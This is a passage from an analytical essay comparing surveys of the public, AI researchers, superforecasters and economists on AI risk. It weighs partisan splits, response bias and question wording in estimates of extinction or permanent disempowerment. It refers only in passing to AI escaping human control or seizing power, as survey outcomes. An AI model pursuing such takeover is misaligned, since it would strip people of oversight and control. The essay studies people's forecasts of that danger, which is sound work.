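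General AI concern followed a similar course. In the Rasmussen poll of spring 2025, 74% of liberals and 73% of conservatives were at least somewhat concerned. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported concern among 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats that June. A year later, 40% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll were mostly concerned. By September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Concern about jobs remains bipartisan, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which reports on an October poll by AP-NORC.

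The gap opened because liberals became more worried about extinction, while conservatives did not become less concerned. Identity-protective cognition would instead lead us to expect conservatives to dismiss the danger as it became associated with regulating business. Distrust of the people in charge of AI is a plausible explanation for the rise in liberals' worry. In 2025, when the parties were equally concerned about AI, Pew found that they already differed widely in their trust in the United States to regulate it. Liberals may have concluded that a Republican administration would not restrain the companies.

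It is less likely that voters were just following their party's position, at least until the spring. In NBC's March 2026 poll, 33% of voters said neither party was good at dealing with AI and 24% saw no difference between them. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct the poll, described the issue as "up for grabs".

In 2012, Kahan and colleagues asked about 1,500 American adults how serious a risk climate change posed, and measured their knowledge of basic science and skill with numbers. Disagreement was largest among the most scientifically literate, whereas it should have been smallest among them if ignorance were the cause. Among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, the more literate were slightly more worried, while among those with hierarchical and individualist values, the more literate were less worried.

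Kahan and colleagues argued that this is a reasonable way for individuals to behave, even though the collective result is bad. One voter's opinion has no effect on the climate, but holding the wrong opinion can cost that voter friends. People who are good at reasoning use the skill to defend the view their group expects. To test whether the same happens with AI, we could fit an equation such as

concern = a + b × literacy + c × liberal + d × (literacy × liberal)

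where "liberal" is 1 for liberals and 0 for conservatives. The gap between the two camps is c + d × literacy. If d is zero, the gap is the same at every level of literacy. If c and d are both positive, it widens as people learn more, which is the climate pattern.

We can't calculate d from the polls above, because they report education and politics separately. d could be large even if education appeared to make no difference overall. Suppose half of non-graduates are worried about extinction whatever their politics, while 70% of liberal graduates and 30% of conservative graduates are. If there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, half of all graduates are worried too. A gap this extreme is impossible on the question of losing control of AI, since 86% of graduates agreed and the two parties were only five points apart. A large d is more plausible for concern about extinction, now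 that liberals and conservatives have diverged on it. In 2023 neither answer identified a person as liberal or conservative, so educated people had no party position to defend.

### Religion and apocalyptic belief

Many American Christians, especially evangelicals, believe that we are living in the end times. This belief could make extinction by AI seem more plausible to them, since they already expect the world to end, but it could just as easily make extinction by AI seem impossible, if they believe only God can end the world.

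The evidence on whether belief in the end times drives worry about AI is indirect. On YouGov's August 2025 list, 19% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats picked a religious apocalypse as a likely cause of extinction. Republicans picked AI at least as often as Democrats did, so religious fears don't seem to have displaced it. In the Rasmussen poll, 69% of evangelical Christians and 71% of atheists were at least somewhat concerned about AI in general. Evangelicals were slightly more likely to be very concerned (34% to 28%), but the sample included only 90 atheists, so that gap is well within the margin of error. If belief in the end times were a major source of unease about AI, evangelicals should stand out more. A direct test would be to ask the same people about both biblical prophecy and extinction by AI.

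### How much the traits explain together

Crosstabs compare people on one trait at a time and don't account for overlap between traits. Travis M. used a single regression to estimate the effect of each of twelve traits while holding the others constant: age, gender, education, knowledge of AI, three measures of conservatism, social class, income, how urban the person's area was, religiosity and spirituality. Being a woman and being spiritual each predicted slightly more concern. The other traits did not predict concern. They included religiosity, which is another reason to doubt that religious doctrine drives the fear.

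Together, the twelve traits explained 8% of the variance in concern. This means that predicting each person's score from the traits, instead of guessing the average for everyone, would reduce the total squared error by 8%, but the typical error by only about 4%. Some of the 8% is likely noise, because a regression always fits some chance patterns. With 403 people, twelve traits unrelated to concern would explain about 3% of the variance on average, so the true figure is probably nearer 5%.

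A trait can explain little of the variance in concern even when crosstabs show a large gap. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were concerned, but gender explains only about 3% of the variance. Guessing that every respondent was concerned would be right 56% of the time, and guessing "concerned" for women and "not concerned" for men would raise that only to 59%. Most of the disagreement about AI is between people of the same sex, and the same holds within groups defined by the other traits.

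The outcome in this regression was each person's average concern over the 16 possible harms, so the result applies to general AI concern. Only one of the harms was superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything, and its definition didn't mention extinction. Averaging can also hide patterns in single issues. More conservative people were less concerned about AI increasing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), but these links disappeared in the average. Careless answers can't account for much of the 92% of variation that the regression left unexplained. People's answers about different harms had an average correlation of 0.48, which makes a 16-item average a fairly consistent measure.

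Travis M. also wrote, using data from October 2025, that concern about AI "has not been politicized. Yet." By September 2026, liberals and conservatives were 17 points apart on extinction in YouGov's polling. Politics would probably carry more weight in a new regression on extinction concern, but a 17-point gap between two groups of equal size explains only about 3% of the variance.

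## What AI researchers say

In January 2024, journalists reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A team at University College London later found that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, and presented this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets. Both figures come from surveys of thousands of people who publish AI research. The two figures are compatible because the 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people.

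### The AI Impacts survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts of AI's progress and effects from 2,778 researchers. Katja Grace leads these surveys for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and ran the first in 2016. In October 2023, the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 15% of those with a working email address replied. The team described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and offered $50 for taking part because payment had brought in many more replies in a pilot.

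Most questions were answered by far fewer than 2,778 people because each person received a random selection of them, not because many people refused to answer. According to Grace's *FAQ* (2025), on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey.

The answers reflect what researchers thought when ChatGPT was less than a year old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon", but the group doesn't seem to have published them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, still uses the 2023 figures as its benchmark for AI researchers' views.

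Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They wrote three versions of the question and gave each respondent one at random.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
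| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the question in the top row, half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half contributed at least 13.7 points, so their average answer was at least 27%. The typical researcher therefore thought the outcome unlikely, but many put its probability at about one in six or higher.

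In another part of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. If such machines are the main danger, this mean should have been higher than the other question's, since respondents were told to assume the machines would exist. Largely the same people answered both questions, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap. Perhaps people are less inclined to give an extreme outcome a very high probability when they also have to assign probabilities to four others.

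About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. Some 55% of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

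The survey question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but newspapers simplified it to AI wiping out humanity. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two outcomes. Some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, so the median for extinction alone could be well below 5%.

### Why losing control seemed likelier than any AI disaster

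The question about losing control of AI drew the highest answers, with a median of 10%, although it describes only one of the ways AI could end humanity. Someone might also use an AI that is fully under control to design a plague. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through AI in general, so its median should have been no higher than the 5% given for the general question.

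Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But chance is unlikely to explain the 3.2-point difference between the means, because its 95% margin of error is about 2.3 points. In the smaller 2022 AI Impacts survey, the medians for the same two questions were 5% and 10%.

This looks like the conjunction fallacy that YouGov saw in its poll of the public. An AI that humans can't control suggests a specific story, which can make extinction seem more likely than the vague phrase "future AI advances" does. Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be *if* humans lost control, which could reasonably be a higher number. The jump from 5% to 10% probably exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next.

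The 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

### Who didn't reply, and other criticisms

Since 85% of the researchers didn't reply, the median for the whole field could differ from the one Grace and colleagues reported. On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Suppose that only 48% of those who stayed silent would have done so. The share among everyone invited would then be

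0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% = 49.5%

and the median would fall below 5%. A difference of ten points between those who replied and those who didn't would therefore be enough to undo the headline.

Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who had replied to their survey with 589 who hadn't. Women, people in industry and people with at least 1,000 citations were each about a third less likely than average to reply. These traits had little connection with people's forecasts, though women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. The comparison can't show whether people who replied held different opinions from people of the same sex, type of employer and citation count who didn't.

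Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of superhuman machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about AI. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the subject, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced the overall median by themselves.

This doesn't rule out the opposite problem, that sceptics stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. If that 10% would all have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents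 resembled the respondents, the 58% would fall to 53% and the median would stay at 5%. The median would drop below 5% only if about 16% or more had declined for that reason.

A median of 2% or 3% for the whole field is therefore quite possible. The minority with higher estimates is much harder to explain away. Among respondents, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If people who didn't reply were only half as likely to estimate the chance that high, more than a fifth of the field would still do so.

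Dietterich objected that the questions themselves took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. He pointed out that some of them require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. This is a fair criticism of the question about long-run outcomes, but the three questions about extinction don't require this assumption, and their medians were the same or higher. Grace adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

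Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The results on losing control suggest that specifying a mechanism wouldn't have lowered the estimates. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues for leaving out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that junior people would be more likely to respond because they have fewer emails to answer. The lower response rate among highly cited researchers is consistent with this.

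Other critics pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports effective altruism, paid for the survey. Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please a funder, and that much of the survey's funding went to respondents to reduce bias. The team published its questions and the anonymised answers, so critics can check the analysis. Sympathy with the funder's views could still have influenced which questions the team asked.

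### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) objects to asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that this treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides the variety of their concerns. In the summer of 2024, the University College London team instead asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

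The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted papers in AI-related categories on a preprint server since 2020. This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveyed and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team did not pay participants, and it analysed 4,260 completed surveys.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey. About 5% of those invited finished it, compared with 14% for AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while Grace gives 4%, which counts only the surveys O'Donovan's team analysed. Non-response is therefore at least as serious a problem here as for AI Impacts, and O'Donovan's team didn't report a comparison of respondents with non-respondents.

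Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3.4% named existential risk, according to the full results in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. A separate category, alignment and control (making AI follow human values and remain under human control), accounted for 4.0%. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Only 1.4% said nothing worried them.

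The researchers sorted each answer into up to three of 51 categories, so every category is small. Between 4.0% and 8.4% of respondents named existential risk, alignment and control, or human disempowerment, depending on how much those categories overlap. At 8.4%, the three combined would rank just behind misinformation. But merging similar categories also raises the share for the most common concerns. Karanam found that nearly 25% mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Under any grouping, most respondents named something other than losing control of AI or going extinct.

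This is compatible with a median probability of 5%. Imagine 100 researchers who answer both questions:

| Number of researchers | Their probability of extinction | Their greatest worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1% | Misinformation |
| 30 | 5% | Lost jobs |
| 27 | 20% | Malicious use |
| 3 | 70% | Extinction |

Among the 100 researchers, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is 5% and the mean is 9.4%, yet only 3% name extinction as their greatest worry. The 27 researchers who put the probability at 20% consider extinction a serious danger, but they worry more about criminals and governments that could misuse AI today.

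Even so, the low share suggests that most researchers don't rank their worries by expected deaths. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than almost any other harm on the list could cause, so anyone ranking that way would put extinction first. Researchers may give more weight to harms that are already happening, or they may rarely think about extinction until someone asks for a number. Similarly, just over half of AI Impacts' respondents called the problem of getting AI to do what people want very important or among the field's most important, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Voters in The Argument's poll showed a similar gap between calling extinction likely and treating AI as a priority.

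The other answers in the London survey suggest that researchers are mostly hopeful. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao and colleagues classed 41% as ambivalent because those scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. Both results measure general concern about AI.

### Specialists in AI risk

Extinction is also unlikely to come up when experts consider only the next few years. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 specialists in AI risk, including policy advisers, governance experts and technical researchers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

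Each expert chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them over the following five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), concentration of power (24%), and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice received only about twice that share.

Extinction was not one of the 24 options, but an expert who feared it could have chosen AI that pursues its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities, or weapons. Saeri and colleagues picked a five-year horizon so that experts could draw on visible trends while leaving time for sudden advances. That horizon also discouraged experts who feared extinction from choosing those options. If an expert sees a 10% chance of extinction by AI over 75 years, and the danger is the same every year, the chance in the next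 five years is only about 0.7%. It is lower still if the danger depends on machines that don't yet exist. That expert could sensibly choose cyberattacks, which are already happening.

The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no new precautions. In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A wave of cybercrime could qualify without killing anyone, so these figures aren't directly comparable to the AI Impacts estimates of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

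The panel was probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Some members had nominated themselves, and experts estimated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both practices may have raised the estimates.

The leaders of the AI safety field gave much higher probabilities of extinction than ordinary AI researchers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked its invited guests how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. On the closest AI Impacts question, which had a 100-year limit, AI researchers' median was 5% and their mean 14.4%. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers.

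Selection could account for much of this gap. The organisers invited people who had built careers on preventing AI catastrophe, and people who consider a danger negligible rarely do that. Critics within the field also complained that the guest list favoured one school of thought about AI safety. The survey is useful for showing how much the leaders disagree. Nine of the 59 put the probability at 70% or more, and some objected to combining extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome.

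Even among these leaders, high probability estimates didn't determine priorities. 73% of them said people working on existential risk should direct more effort to the danger of humans seizing power with the help of AI. On average, the leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI taking over by itself.

### No proven skill at forecasting

AI researchers know how current systems work, but nobody has shown that they are good at predicting events decades away. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and note that experts in other fields have often forecast poorly. Dietterich doubts that many respondents analyzed the risk carefully before giving a number.

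Their forecasts of AI progress contain a large inconsistency. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. People who named a year for a 50% chance of machines mastering every task put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years.

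Estimates of extinction risk could be just as sensitive to how the question is asked. College graduates' estimates changed when Karger and colleagues asked for odds instead of percentages. Grace doubts that this effect explains the 5% median, because a researcher who meant one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%. This reasoning holds only if the researcher had a definite number in mind.

Averaging thousands of people's guesses can cancel out individual errors, so the average is sometimes more accurate than most of the guesses. This works best when people make different mistakes. AI researchers read many of the same papers and work with the same systems, so they may be wrong in the same direction, and surveying more of them wouldn't correct that.

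## Forecasters, economists and other specialists

Unlike AI researchers, superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, but few of them specialise in AI. Most earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Economists study how earlier technologies affected the societies that adopted them. If superforecasters and economists see much less danger than AI specialists do, either side could be wrong.

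### The tournament of 2022

Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, as part of the same project that produced their experiment with odds and percentages. It ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its estimates are now dated. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

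The organisers could reward accuracy on questions due by 2030. Because a correct forecast of extinction can't be rewarded, they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts for later dates, and rewarded those who did this best. They also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that the organisers asked separately about extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) and catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dead within five years). The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the AI and nuclear war rows, the experts are specialists in that danger.

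| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

In the tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, AI experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. Measured in percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. But the experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore didn't cleanly compare knowledge of AI with skill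 at forecasting.

The questions also left out permanent disempowerment, which the AI Impacts survey of researchers included. A superforecaster who expected AI to seize power but leave most people alive could have answered zero to both questions about AI.

Superforecasters still thought the danger was worth addressing. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

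### Who was right about AI progress

The institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so by more, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
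| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of between two and four. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would give a factor of about 65.

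Superforecasters' more cautious forecasts were more accurate than experts' on green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was nearly twice as large. The experts had expected faster progress in both fields and were more accurate in only one. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than simply predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

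### What a good record says about extinction

The institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the scored questions and views about long-term risk. One reason is that the two camps gave nearly the same answers to those questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

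There is also a more basic problem. A forecaster's record is informative when it covers many similar events, because we can check whether things given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Even survival would tell us very little. Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without AI having killed everyone. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 99.62% and AI experts gave it 97%, so the outcome would favour the superforecasters by a factor of

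0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.03

The four AI results in the table above were much stronger evidence, but about how fast AI improves, which is a different question.

The speed of progress matters to the risk because AI must become very capable before it can wipe out humanity. If superforecasters gave low estimates only because they thought such AI was far off, their mistake about progress would undermine those estimates. A survey after the tournament allows a rough check. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They could take AGI to mean AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour. The median estimate was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Without that assumption, the same groups' median estimates for extinction by AI were 0.225% and 2%.

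Assuming early AGI narrowed the gap from a factor of nine to a factor of six. Even this may exaggerate the effect, because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, for which the medians in the main tournament were already 1% and 6%. Only 23 AI experts answered, but the result suggests that most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do rather than when it would arrive. With a deadline of 2200, the estimates were closer, at 3% and 7%.

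The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. As of December 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that a few prominent people already argue that AGI has arrived. A 1% chance now looks far too low, whatever Bostrom decides.

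### The expert panel since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute started in June 2025, provides newer and broader evidence. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

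In the first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed little in how fast they expected AI to advance and spread, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. The public usually expected less progress than the experts did. For example, the median expert thought AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

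Two survey waves from spring 2026 compare experts, superforecasters and the public. The first three rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the last from its survey on major risks. The impact scale runs up to 10, and credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
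| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's expected impact by 2040: average in mid-2025, then in spring 2026 | 7.86, then 8.06 | 7.50, then 7.89 | 7.18, then 7.25 |
| Median year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

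Superforecasters' expectations for AI have largely caught up with those of experts. They raised their estimate of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts did, and they now expect AGI slightly earlier (2047 against 2050, assuming it arrives this century). They also consider a serious AI accident or attack somewhat more likely than experts do, but are more optimistic about AI's overall effect.

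The public is gloomier than either group about AI's overall effect, yet gives a much lower chance of a serious disaster. Here too, general concern about AI and expectations of catastrophe diverge. The public's lower estimate is also hard to reconcile with the Yahoo/YouGov poll, in which 53% of Americans said it was likely that AI would destroy humanity, though that poll set no time limit.

The Forecasting Research Institute published median estimates for AI catastrophe only for experts as a whole. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1% and 5%, and the typical expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

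These figures cast doubt on how representative the tournament's AI experts were. In 2022, with no assumption about the speed of progress, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The newer panel's median is only 10% even if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Both surveys set the threshold for a catastrophe at a tenth of humanity. AI advanced greatly between the two surveys, which should have pushed estimates up. The most likely explanation is that the tournament attracted unusually worried experts.

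In the panel's best-known statistic, experts estimated that 23% of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, an error that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 20% rather than zero.

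Like the tournament's participants, the panel has underestimated AI. In 2025, the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI in November 2026. That doesn't prove a 20% forecast wrong, but a quarter of the experts had put the chance at 10% or less.

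In spring 2026, the panel also expected that by the end of the year, the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already come close, at 3.1 hours.

### Economists and philosophers

Economists are the best-studied group outside AI, although most of the evidence is about growth and jobs, not extinction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, so those who did had an unusual interest in the question.

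On average, economists gave a 14% chance that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The groups differed more about what would follow. Asked to assume this rapid progress, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Growth of 3.5% would be high for the United States today but not unprecedented. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how fast it would arrive. Answers to the tournament's follow-up questions suggested the same about disagreement over extinction.

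We can't convert these growth forecasts into extinction estimates. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction and someone who gives none could both give 3.5% as their median growth forecast, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst tenth of outcomes are.

The economists Growiec and Prettner write that members of their profession often consider both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth hugely exaggerated. This is their impression rather than a survey result. Even a low estimate of the risk needn't mean complacency. In their model, a planner acting for humanity's benefit would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build the technology at all if the risk couldn't be reduced to zero.

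The comparison for philosophers is older and weaker. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, including people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Respondents estimated the chance that much more capable machines would follow within 30 years of machines reaching human level. The median was 60% at the philosophy conference, 50% among highly cited AI researchers and 90% at conferences on AGI. Philosophers who attend a conference on AI are hardly typical of their field, and the question wasn't about danger.

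These surveys show that economists and computer scientists expect similar progress, but not whether they see the same risk of extinction. The panel's published categories also don't list philosophers, security specialists or biosecurity specialists separately.

### Base rates or unfamiliar arguments?

One explanation for lower estimates outside AI safety is that forecasters and economists start from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Technology has never wiped out humanity, and superforecasters in the tournament repeatedly pointed out that AI had a long history of falling short of predictions. They also doubted that anything could reach every isolated community, which would be necessary to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Economists in the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues likewise cited historical growth rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies.

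The tournament's forecasts on nuclear war support this explanation. Nuclear specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from nuclear war was about seven times that of superforecasters, almost the same ratio as for AI. The case that nuclear war could be disastrous has been familiar for decades, so ignorance of it can't explain the gap. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests a general difference in outlook. But part of the disagreement was particular to AI, because AI experts' estimate for AI catastrophe was nearly six times that of superforecasters, while the ratio for catastrophe from all causes combined was only about two.

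Base rates are a good starting point when past cases resemble the new one. With AI, it is unclear which past cases count, and people who relied on base rates have recently misjudged the speed of progress. Extinction looks very unlikely if we compare AI with earlier technologies that alarmed people, but less unlikely if we compare it with the arrival of a more capable species. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only a species that has survived can look back at its record.

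The other explanation is that people outside AI safety don't know the specific arguments for the danger. If so, several months of discussion with experts should have raised superforecasters' estimates. But few people on either side changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to be persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they would never face the embarrassment of seeing a long-range forecast proved wrong.

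The test was less thorough than it sounds. Participants commenting on the institute's announcement described slow written exchanges, hasty notes and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. With so many questions to cover, nobody could spend long on AI. Each group also misunderstood the other, and the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

Superforecasters' later behavior fits the base-rate explanation better. Months of argument in 2022 did not change their minds, but after watching AI improve, they raised their forecasts of its impact by more than the experts did. We would expect this from people who rely on the historical record. They have not yet been shown to revise their extinction forecasts in the same way, and the record on extinction can't change until it is too late.

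Some skilled forecasters give high estimates. Samotsvety, a small group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. A takeover is a broader outcome than extinction. Several members also had ties to effective altruism, so the group's figure is no more neutral than that of the tournament's experts.

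## People who work for AI and technology companies

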